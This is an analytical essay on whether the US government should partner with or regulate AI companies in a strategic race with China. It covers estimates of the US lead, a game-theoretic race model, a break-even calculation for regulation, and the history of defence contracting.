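# Whether Government Should Partner With or Constrain Technology Companies in a Strategic Race

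## What partnership and constraint mean

Governments partner with technology companies through contracts, research money, shared intelligence or investment, and constrain them through laws, licences, export controls or antitrust orders. Most governments do both, often to the same company in the same year. The balance is harder to strike when a government believes it is racing a rival state for a technology that will determine which of them is stronger. Many officials in Washington now believe the United States is in such a race with China over artificial intelligence (AI).

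A race makes the government more dependent on the companies, because it needs their speed, and leaves it less time to check what they do. Both effects appear in the 9 January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He reasoned that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. Putting speed first may be right for a given model, but Hegseth decided to do so for all models in advance.

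### Definitions

Partnership is government help that a company accepts by agreement, such as a contract, funding, shared intelligence, joint testing or investment. Constraint is a limit that a company must obey whether or not it agrees, such as a law, a licence, an export control or an antitrust order. A contract with harsh terms is therefore still partnership if the company can turn it down, and a mild reporting law is still constraint. Government testing of a model before release is partnership if the developer invites it, but constraint if a statute makes the developer wait for the government's verdict. The White House accord on "super intelligence" of September 2026 counts as partnership because it is not legally enforceable, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. Consent is a matter of degree, though, and a company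 whose largest customer is the government may not feel free to refuse it.

A strategic race is a contest in which states believe that reaching a technology first, or staying ahead in it, gives lasting power over rivals. The definition depends on belief because a government can act as if it were in a race even when its rival has other aims, and its actions will still affect its companies.

Governments also differ on what winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", held the economic view. He defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk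 of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that the first state to build AI far more capable than people could dominate all others. A government that wants market share will push its companies to sell abroad, but if it fears a decisive weapon, it will want them to restrict access to their best systems.

The lead is how many months one side's best systems are ahead of the other's. Drag is the time that a rule or procedure adds to developing or releasing a product. A delay to one product does not necessarily shorten a country's lead by the same amount, so drag can't simply be subtracted from the lead. Still, a review that holds back a model for three weeks looks trivial if the lead is a year and serious if it is a month.

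Accountability means that someone outside the deal (a legislature, court, auditor, journalist or member of the public) can see what the parties decided, question it and impose a consequence. It can fail even where good rules exist. In a panel discussion transcribed in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed to a data centre in Memphis that had harmed the people living near it. Duffy said the permitting process that should have protected them was already in place, but the rush to support AI had cut it short. Duffy also said that Americans do not know who finances AI development or what their taxes pay for, so they have little to question.

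### The roles a government can hold

A government can stand in at least five relations to the same company, and it wants something different in each.

| Role | What the government does | What it wants in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys products for its own use | The newest product, soon, on its own terms |
| Funder | Pays for research or supplies data and computing power | Work that the market would not pay for |
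| Owner | Holds shares or runs the project itself | A return, and a say in decisions |
| Tester | Examines products for faults and dangers | Time, access and freedom to report bad news |
| Regulator | Sets limits and punishes breaches | Compliance, even where it slows the company |

Hegseth's strategy puts two of these roles in conflict within one department. As a customer, the department wants the latest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made that a main criterion for future procurement. The department also tests what it buys. Yet the same document lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. If a tester found a fault on day 25, asking for another month would make the tester a blocker, but staying silent would defeat the purpose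 of the test.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and contracting now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The department is keeping the tests that Congress requires, and its strategy calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. But those experiments take place after the system is in use, when a fault does more damage.

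### How AI differs from earlier strategic technologies

The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the US government paid for the atomic bomb, owned the results and kept them secret. Private firms, by contrast, fund and own AI. The Department of War plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that investors are putting into the American AI industry. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 at $1.8 billion, compared with $13 billion for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone. A government that supplies a small part of the money cannot steer the work by threatening to withdraw its funding.

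Companies also sell AI to the public. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline runs from public release, so the armed forces expect to receive a new model after ordinary customers do. Secrecy is the traditional way to control a strategic technology, but it is hard to apply to a product that anyone can subscribe to. Faults affect civilians as well as soldiers, so the public has a direct interest in the rules.

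Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reckons that international governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Belfield counts this as an advantage because those companies need huge, visible data centres and chips from a concentrated supply chain, which officials can find and inspect. The drawback is that officials must rely largely on the firms they oversee for expertise about the technology. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses predominated, and that senators repeated the industry's claims about future benefits without the original caveats. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry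 it oversees. Leach's evidence shows shared language, but not that the testimony changed any senator's vote.

Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* saw both benefits and drawbacks in relying on private firms. They thought a market economy gives the United States an edge over China, much as American industry outproduced the Soviet Union in the Cold War. But they also thought the strategy assumes that a technological lead automatically becomes a military advantage, and that it may do too little to direct work towards defence needs. AI has some precedent in the drug, chemical and defence industries. Belfield notes that all three make products people can misuse, and that governments both regulate and work with them.

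### How the race with China became an argument

The current race argument dates from July 2017, when China's State Council issued its "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council calls AI a "strategic technology" and resolves to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. American readers focused on the 2030 date. They paid less attention to the Council's admissions that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory, its intention to let companies choose the technical path, and its call for AI laws and safety assessments by 2025.

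American companies soon used the plan to argue against regulation and for public funding. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His notes for a hearing that April, which a press photographer captured, made a similar argument against antitrust action: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces this reasoning in later disputes over privacy and competition law, including a 2021 paper in which a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook presented a set of House antitrust bills as threats to national security. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funds to keep up, according to a *New Yorker*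 report that Transformer cites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) One of the officials later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

The US government also took up the argument. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on returning to office in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that year presented deregulation as the way to win. By September 2026 Trump had summed up the case as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).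 *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records a House Republican speaking of "an arms race with China".

People have thus cited the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants tighter limits on chip sales to China to keep the United States ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, cites the same goal in calling such limits misguided. Not every official has drawn the conclusion that the companies wanted. In its 2021 order on competition, the Biden administration called for more domestic competition in response to the threat of foreign monopolies, and expressly rejected tolerating domestic monopolies.

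The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology firms, has made the most sustained case against the argument. In 2023 it said that industry and security officials were using talk of a race to resist regulation. Two years later it described a second stage, in which the same talk also brought investment, subsidies and export policy that favoured the dominant firms, until they looked too strategically important to fail. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher critique, that the contest with China began as a fiction and the real race is among American companies.

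These critics have good evidence about who gains from the argument, but that evidence does not settle whether it is true. A company can profit from a correct warning, and the State Council did write of international competition in 2017. Some of the critics also have ties of their own. Transformer, which considers the race overstated, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

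### Four positions

The Trump administration favours light rules and close partnership. On this view, America's advantage lies in private capital and fast competition, and mandatory domestic checks would weaken its position against a rival that may not impose them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the White House accord's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

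Supporters of binding rules doubt that companies will keep policing themselves when each fears falling behind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working within the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. The AI Now Institute puts more emphasis on privacy and antitrust law, which would bind the largest firms whatever they are building.

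A third group would have the government own the technology or run the project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this proposal as an example of the racing it opposes. Public ownership would let officials direct the work without negotiating with companies, but it would also leave the state to regulate itself.

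Advocates of a negotiated slowdown want to change the race rather than win it. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing risks three disasters (being overtaken, a war, and loss of human control over AI) and that the United States should put safety and cooperation first. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently second, and proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal.

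Few of the people involved consistently favor either partnership or constraint. Amodei signed the voluntary accord, wants binding law, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slower pace, first among companies in democracies and then with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his condition is that China must not overtake, so the chip restrictions stay. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that the industry should slow down. Trump refused for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The executives also have an interest in a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei sees this as removing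 an obstacle to caution, but a smaller competitor might see the leading firms asking the government to keep every company in its current position.

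## When rules cost a lead and when they do not

The case against binding AI rules in the United States starts from the country's short lead over China. In June 2026 David Sacks put that lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A month earlier he had rejected an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "The real issue is not what the American labs do," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He worried that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months.

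In its strongest form, the argument is that the lead is so short one slow review could use it up. Delays also compound, because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, so getting one model late delays its successor too. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rival's victory could be permanent if a state with far superior AI used it to stop others from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has added that safety discoveries tend to spread to everyone while the gains from being first stay with the leader. This creates a free-rider problem, because a country that slows down for safety bears the delay alone while its rival shares the benefit.

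The least certain question is whether the loss from a delay compounds. If both sides improve at the same steady rate, a six-week delay shortens the lead by six weeks, and the loss is still six weeks a year later. The loss grows only if being ahead makes a company improve faster. That becomes more plausible as AI does more of the research, but an estimate of the gap in months is not evidence that it is happening.

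### How long the lead is

Estimates of the lead from 2026 range from about three months to about a year. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Dario Amodei gives the loosest estimate, saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

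The estimates vary partly because they compare different things. Sacks and Amodei were comparing two countries, while Raschka and Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that stay on the developer's computers. The results are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Raschka's list also includes an American one, Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days. Such comparisons also miss models that companies withhold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. During those months, the American lead was probably longer than any public ranking showed.

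The size of the gap also depends on the test. Using 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what a user would notice. Results also vary by task. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in mid-2026, ranked first at writing code for web pages, but it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

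Estimates of the gap also depend on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gets its four months by averaging the gaps for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Each day's gap is the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Raschka's figure is for a single day, and single-day figures jump with every release. In yaroslavvb's chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* dates the narrowest gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

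A month's lead can also represent different amounts of progress. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task that models can complete. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 for open ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On those figures, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If both rates held, open models would catch up in under a year, though that is doubtful if copying accounts for part of their faster progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that the model was six months behind and added that "the months are denser now", because more progress fits into each.

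Most estimates of the lead fall between three and ten months, and the differences between them have identifiable causes, so Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, goes too far when he doubts in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that anyone can measure the frontier. Still, the estimates vary too much to support a law that depends on the exact length of the lead. The narrowing of the lead is also weak evidence against regulation, because much of it came after Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI. This timing supports Marcus, who accepts in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap but denies that American rules are the reason.

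### Abiri's three premises

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes on the case for speed in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": governments give up oversight now in the belief that they can win first and tidy up later. He argues that this makes sense only if three premises hold. A burst of unregulated speed must produce a lead that lasts, rules must slow development enough to matter, and getting there first must add more security than light regulation takes away. (He labels the second premise "low drag", although what it requires is that drag be high.)

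Abiri's best evidence concerns the first premise. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that it narrowed because computation keeps getting cheaper, developers publish or leak their work, and researchers change jobs.

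The percentages make the convergence look more complete than it was. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but a test can no longer separate the two sides once both approach full marks. Measured in time, the lead has shrunk but still exists. Sacks only needs the United States never to fall behind, so a five-month lead that American companies keep renewing would be enough. Abiri partly concedes this, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defence.

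Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies down is weaker. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main spur to growth, but the question was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He also cites a 58% cut in the time needed to clear outside data for use, but this is IBM's own figure for an industry standard it had adopted, so it shows little about the effect of laws. He admits that bad rules do harm, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. By his figures it cost banks more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

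Two of Abiri's other examples support his opponents' case. After Congress reformed drug approval, the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri takes this as proof that good procedure saves time, but 9.9 months is still longer than the lead Sacks claims. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they finished a security assessment. Later Chinese models got through within weeks once the paperwork had become routine, which suggests that the first companies under a new rule bear most of the delay.

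The ERNIE case does support Abiri on another point, that the rival's own rules slow it too. In January 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added "(Obviously not.)". By then, China had required security assessments of public chatbots for more than a year. The effect of rules on a race depends on the difference between the two sides' burdens, but that difference can change. Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules before they took effect, partly to help its industry.

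On the third premise, Abiri argues that unregulated speed brings cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can withdraw. He fairly answers the claim that a rival's victory would be permanent by pointing out that losing control of a powerful AI system would be permanent too. But he overstates how certain that loss is when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of systems we cannot control. At least one of his examples is also wrong. He says the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites dates from March 2023 and concerns the first Llama.

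There is a deeper tension between Sacks's first premise and his third. If capabilities spread within months whatever the leader does, American rules cannot hold back a dangerous capability for long, as Sacks himself says about hacking. Abiri answers that other countries must regulate too. In the meantime, domestic rules still have a purpose, because some dangers depend on how well American companies guard a model against theft, whether they keep control of it, and whom they let use it.

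### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

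Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is small, a team gains more by dropping precautions than by being skilled.

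In a Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given the others' choices. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the change also makes the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

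If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so more capable teams take more care. If everyone's capability is public, only Δ, the leader's margin over the second team, matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is the most caution it can take without making it worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when μ = 2. These figures describe the model and are not forecasts.

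| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity generally raise the risk, and so, surprisingly, does more information about capabilities. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, however, extra teams can lower the risk, because a weak team with a reason to gamble rarely wins in a large field. Public information can also be safer than private information when skill and enmity both matter little. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, but note that secrecy, which is mostly safer in the model, makes trust harder to build. Companies now publish benchmark scores with each release, so the public-information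 case is probably the closest to the present race.

The model doesn't include a government, but its formula for the public case can be used to work out the effect of a rule. If a law held every team to full safety, the most capable team would still win, with no risk of disaster. Suppose instead that a law bound only the leader, in a race between two teams with full enmity and a lead of 0.3. Without the law, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the law forces the leader's safety up to 1, the follower can win with a safety just below 0.7, and it will, because at full enmity it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The law would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to about 30%, but the follower would win instead of the leader.

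An onlooker who fears only the disaster would welcome that law, but the leader's own government would not. At an enmity of 0.2 this conflict disappears, because the follower values the leader's success at 0.8, prefers that to a 70% chance of its own, and so stays behind. In this model, a one-sided rule loses the lead only if it requires more safety than Δ/*e*, so a government can require more of its companies when the lead is longer or the rivalry milder.

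The real race has many rounds instead of one finish, and some safety work improves a product instead of slowing it down. Later researchers have added governments to such models. Abiri cites a 2024 paper by Keith Jin Deng Chan, Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime that compares the regulatory strategies of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Russia and China. In their model, minimal regulation never maximises consumer welfare, and strict regulation becomes the best choice when foreign competition is strong. That goes against the usual assumption that competition calls for lighter rules. But the result doesn't address what Sacks fears most, a lasting shift of power to a rival state, because consumer welfare doesn't include it.

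### A break-even calculation

Both sides' concerns fit into one inequality. A rule is worth having if the fall in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm a disaster would do, exceeds the rise in the chance of losing the lead, multiplied by the harm of losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would do 100 units of harm and losing the lead would do 20. A rule that cuts the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points then has a benefit of 2 units, which is 2% of 100. The rule breaks even if it raises the chance of losing the lead by 10 percentage points, since 10% of 20 is also 2.

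The next table varies those numbers and then tests a rule that raises the chance of losing the lead by 5 points.

| Fall in chance of disaster | Cost of disaster | Cost of lost lead | Break-even rise in chance of losing the lead | Is a 5-point rise worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 20 | 10 points | Yes |
| 2 points | 100 | 100 | 2 points | No |
| 2 points | 100 | 5 | 40 points | Yes |
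| 0.5 points | 100 | 20 | 2.5 points | No |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 100 points | Yes |

The second row represents full enmity in the race model, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Someone who believes that will reject most rules that cause any delay. In the last row, a disaster is fifty times as bad as a lost lead, and the rule is worth adopting even if it makes losing certain. People who agree about how AI works can therefore disagree completely about regulation.

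The three premises Abiri disputes correspond to the terms of the inequality. If leads fade quickly anyway, losing one does less harm. If rules cause little delay, they only slightly raise the chance of losing. If speed itself creates danger, rules greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Abiri tries to refute all three premises, but refuting one can settle the matter if the value of its term is extreme enough.

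The two risks are linked, though, because losing the lead to a less careful rival also makes a disaster more likely. Suppose the rival's systems carry 10 points more risk of disaster than the leader's would. The harm from losing the lead then rises from 20 to 30, and the break-even falls from 10 points to about 7. If the rival is more careful, the break-even rises instead. The calculation also excludes the benefits people lose through delay, such as earlier access to medical treatments.

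The hardest quantity to estimate is how much a week of delay raises the chance of losing the lead. A company that slows down voluntarily provides some evidence.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while staff worked on alignment and on protecting the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable successors, with safety work exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on the industry. Freedom Bunker reported that he called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely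 more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect that December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Its median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, perhaps because one company's pause does not stop its competitors. On this estimate, the delay barely reduces the United States' lead, but it also gives the world almost no extra time to prepare. The security work could still matter more than those few days, because a rival that stole the weights would erase the lead at once.

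By contrast, a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days for every American developer could shorten the lead, since 90 days is almost the entire gap that Raschka measured. The wait would restrict only the use of a new model in building the next one, so it would not shorten the lead by 90 days each time, but it would slow developers more as AI does more of the research. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would enforce such a law.

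Outsiders cannot check the voluntary delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October. The blog accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, to Anthropic's claim that it sets an example of responsible practice that others then copy. He argues that it could do that from second place, and that by competing to be first it pushes the others to hurry.

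### Whether the follower slows too

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the follower's speed depends on the leader's, contrary to the assumption so far. Chinese companies have about a tenth of America's computing power, and they partly make up for this by distillation, which means training their own models on the output of stronger American ones. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) describes Sheehan's comparison of these companies to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. If he is right, a rule that slowed American companies would do little to shrink their lead, and racing ahead would do little to extend it.

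Kimi K3 offers mixed evidence on this. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, but that distillation explains nowhere near all of the model's quality. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* credits the company with its own work on data, algorithms and architecture, done with far fewer resources than its American competitors have. So if the leader slowed down, the follower would probably also lose some speed but keep closing the gap. That outlook is less reassuring than Sheehan's, but it is still far from one in which the leader is overtaken at once.

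China might also choose to slow down, though there is little sign of it. Its UN ambassador called in September 2026 for a global framework of "institutional guardrails". But when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Others answer that the leader should extend its lead and use the extra time for safety. This follows from the formula Δ/*e* and is one reason Anthropic supports tighter chip controls. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, from the time of GPT-4, made the related argument that the American lead was large enough to allow regulation even if it held back innovation. The lead is now a matter of months, so that argument is weaker for rules that cause long delays.

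A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. In the race model the leader always does, because the model gives it no other use for the lead. A real company can use the time to win customers or start on the next model, and its nearest competitor is usually another American company. A nine-month lead over China is of little use to a developer whose American rival is two months behind. Staff at competing companies made a similar point in July 2026, in an open letter asking for the means to pace AI development, which Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety both signed (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A rule that bound all American developers equally would let them use the national lead for safety without losing ground to one another. Without such a rule, a company that waits bears the loss alone. Amodei said that by holding Mythos back for four months, Anthropic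 probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

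## Government as customer and research funder

A government that wants a longer lead in the race can buy what companies make or fund their research. When it buys, it pays for the finished product and leaves the company to work out how to make it. Funding research means paying for the attempt, so the government shares the cost of failure and usually gets more say in the method.

A government can encourage companies to develop a product by promising to buy it, even without funding the research. In July 2020 Pfizer agreed to sell the US government 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised it. Pfizer took no American research money, but it knew that a vaccine that worked would sell. Military research contracts often carry a similar unwritten promise. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, cite work by the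 economists Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, who found that companies put more of their own money into research when a contract may lead to later orders without competition. However, the prospect of such orders also favours the company that won the first contract.

### Who bears the risk

Contracts differ mainly in who pays if the work costs more than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum, keeps any savings and pays for any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers pay for any overrun. Under an incentive contract, the two sides share savings and overruns in an agreed ratio.

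Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million. The table shows the company's profit at three possible costs. The prices and fees are invented, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Job costs 90 | Job costs 100 | Job costs 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 110 | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| Fee of 8, and the company takes 30% of savings and overruns | 11 | 8 | −1 |
| Costs plus a fixed fee of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
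| Costs plus a fee of 8% of costs | 7.2 | 8 | 10.4 |

If a company's engineers find a way to save $10 million, the company earns $10 million more under a fixed-price contract. Under a cost-plus contract, it earns nothing extra if its fee is fixed, and loses $0.8 million if its fee is 8% of costs. If finding the saving would take $1 million of staff time that the company can't bill, neither cost-plus contract gives it a financial reason to look, though it may still look to impress auditors or win the next contract.

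Congress outlawed federal contracts that pay a company its costs plus a percentage of those costs during the Second World War, and they are still illegal. Contracts that pay costs plus a fixed fee are still allowed because it is hard to reliably price something that has never been built. In 2011 Boeing agreed to develop the KC-46 tanker aircraft under a capped price, and it has since lost more than $7 billion on the programme. A smaller company could not have absorbed that loss, and the government might have been left with an unfinished aircraft.

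Agencies can also use "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most of the normal procurement rules. Congress first gave this power to NASA in 1958 and later extended it to the Pentagon. The agency and the company negotiate who owns the inventions, what records the company must keep and when it gets paid, often in fixed sums as it reaches each milestone. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype, it can usually award the production contract without holding a second one. These terms attract commercial companies that would not rebuild their accounting systems for one customer. However, officials receive less information about costs, and losing bidders have fewer grounds for a formal protest.

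### Wartime contracts and the checks on them

The US government had almost never paid outsiders for research before June 1940, when President Roosevelt set up a committee of scientists under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2023) reconstructed its record from the archives in *America, Jump-Started*. OSRD signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. The work produced radar systems and mass-produced penicillin, and it included the first research on the atomic bomb.

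The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) chose contractors it expected to deliver good results quickly, and many of its contracts let them keep the patents. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that this turned publicly funded inventions into private property and concentrated the benefits in big business and a few universities. He wanted the government to own the patents and to spread research money more widely after the war. OSRD's director, Vannevar Bush, wanted the best scientists to receive the money and to run the programme with little political control.

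Production contracts raised a more immediate problem, because the armed forces were ordering ships, aircraft and camps faster than anyone could estimate their cost. Senator Harry Truman toured army construction sites in early 1941 and saw waste that cost-plus contracts did nothing to discourage. That March the Senate created a committee under him, with an initial budget of $15,000. The Truman Committee held hundreds of hearings and published its findings during the war. In 1943 it reported that a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio had been selling defective aircraft engines to the army, and that inspectors who objected had been pressured to pass them.

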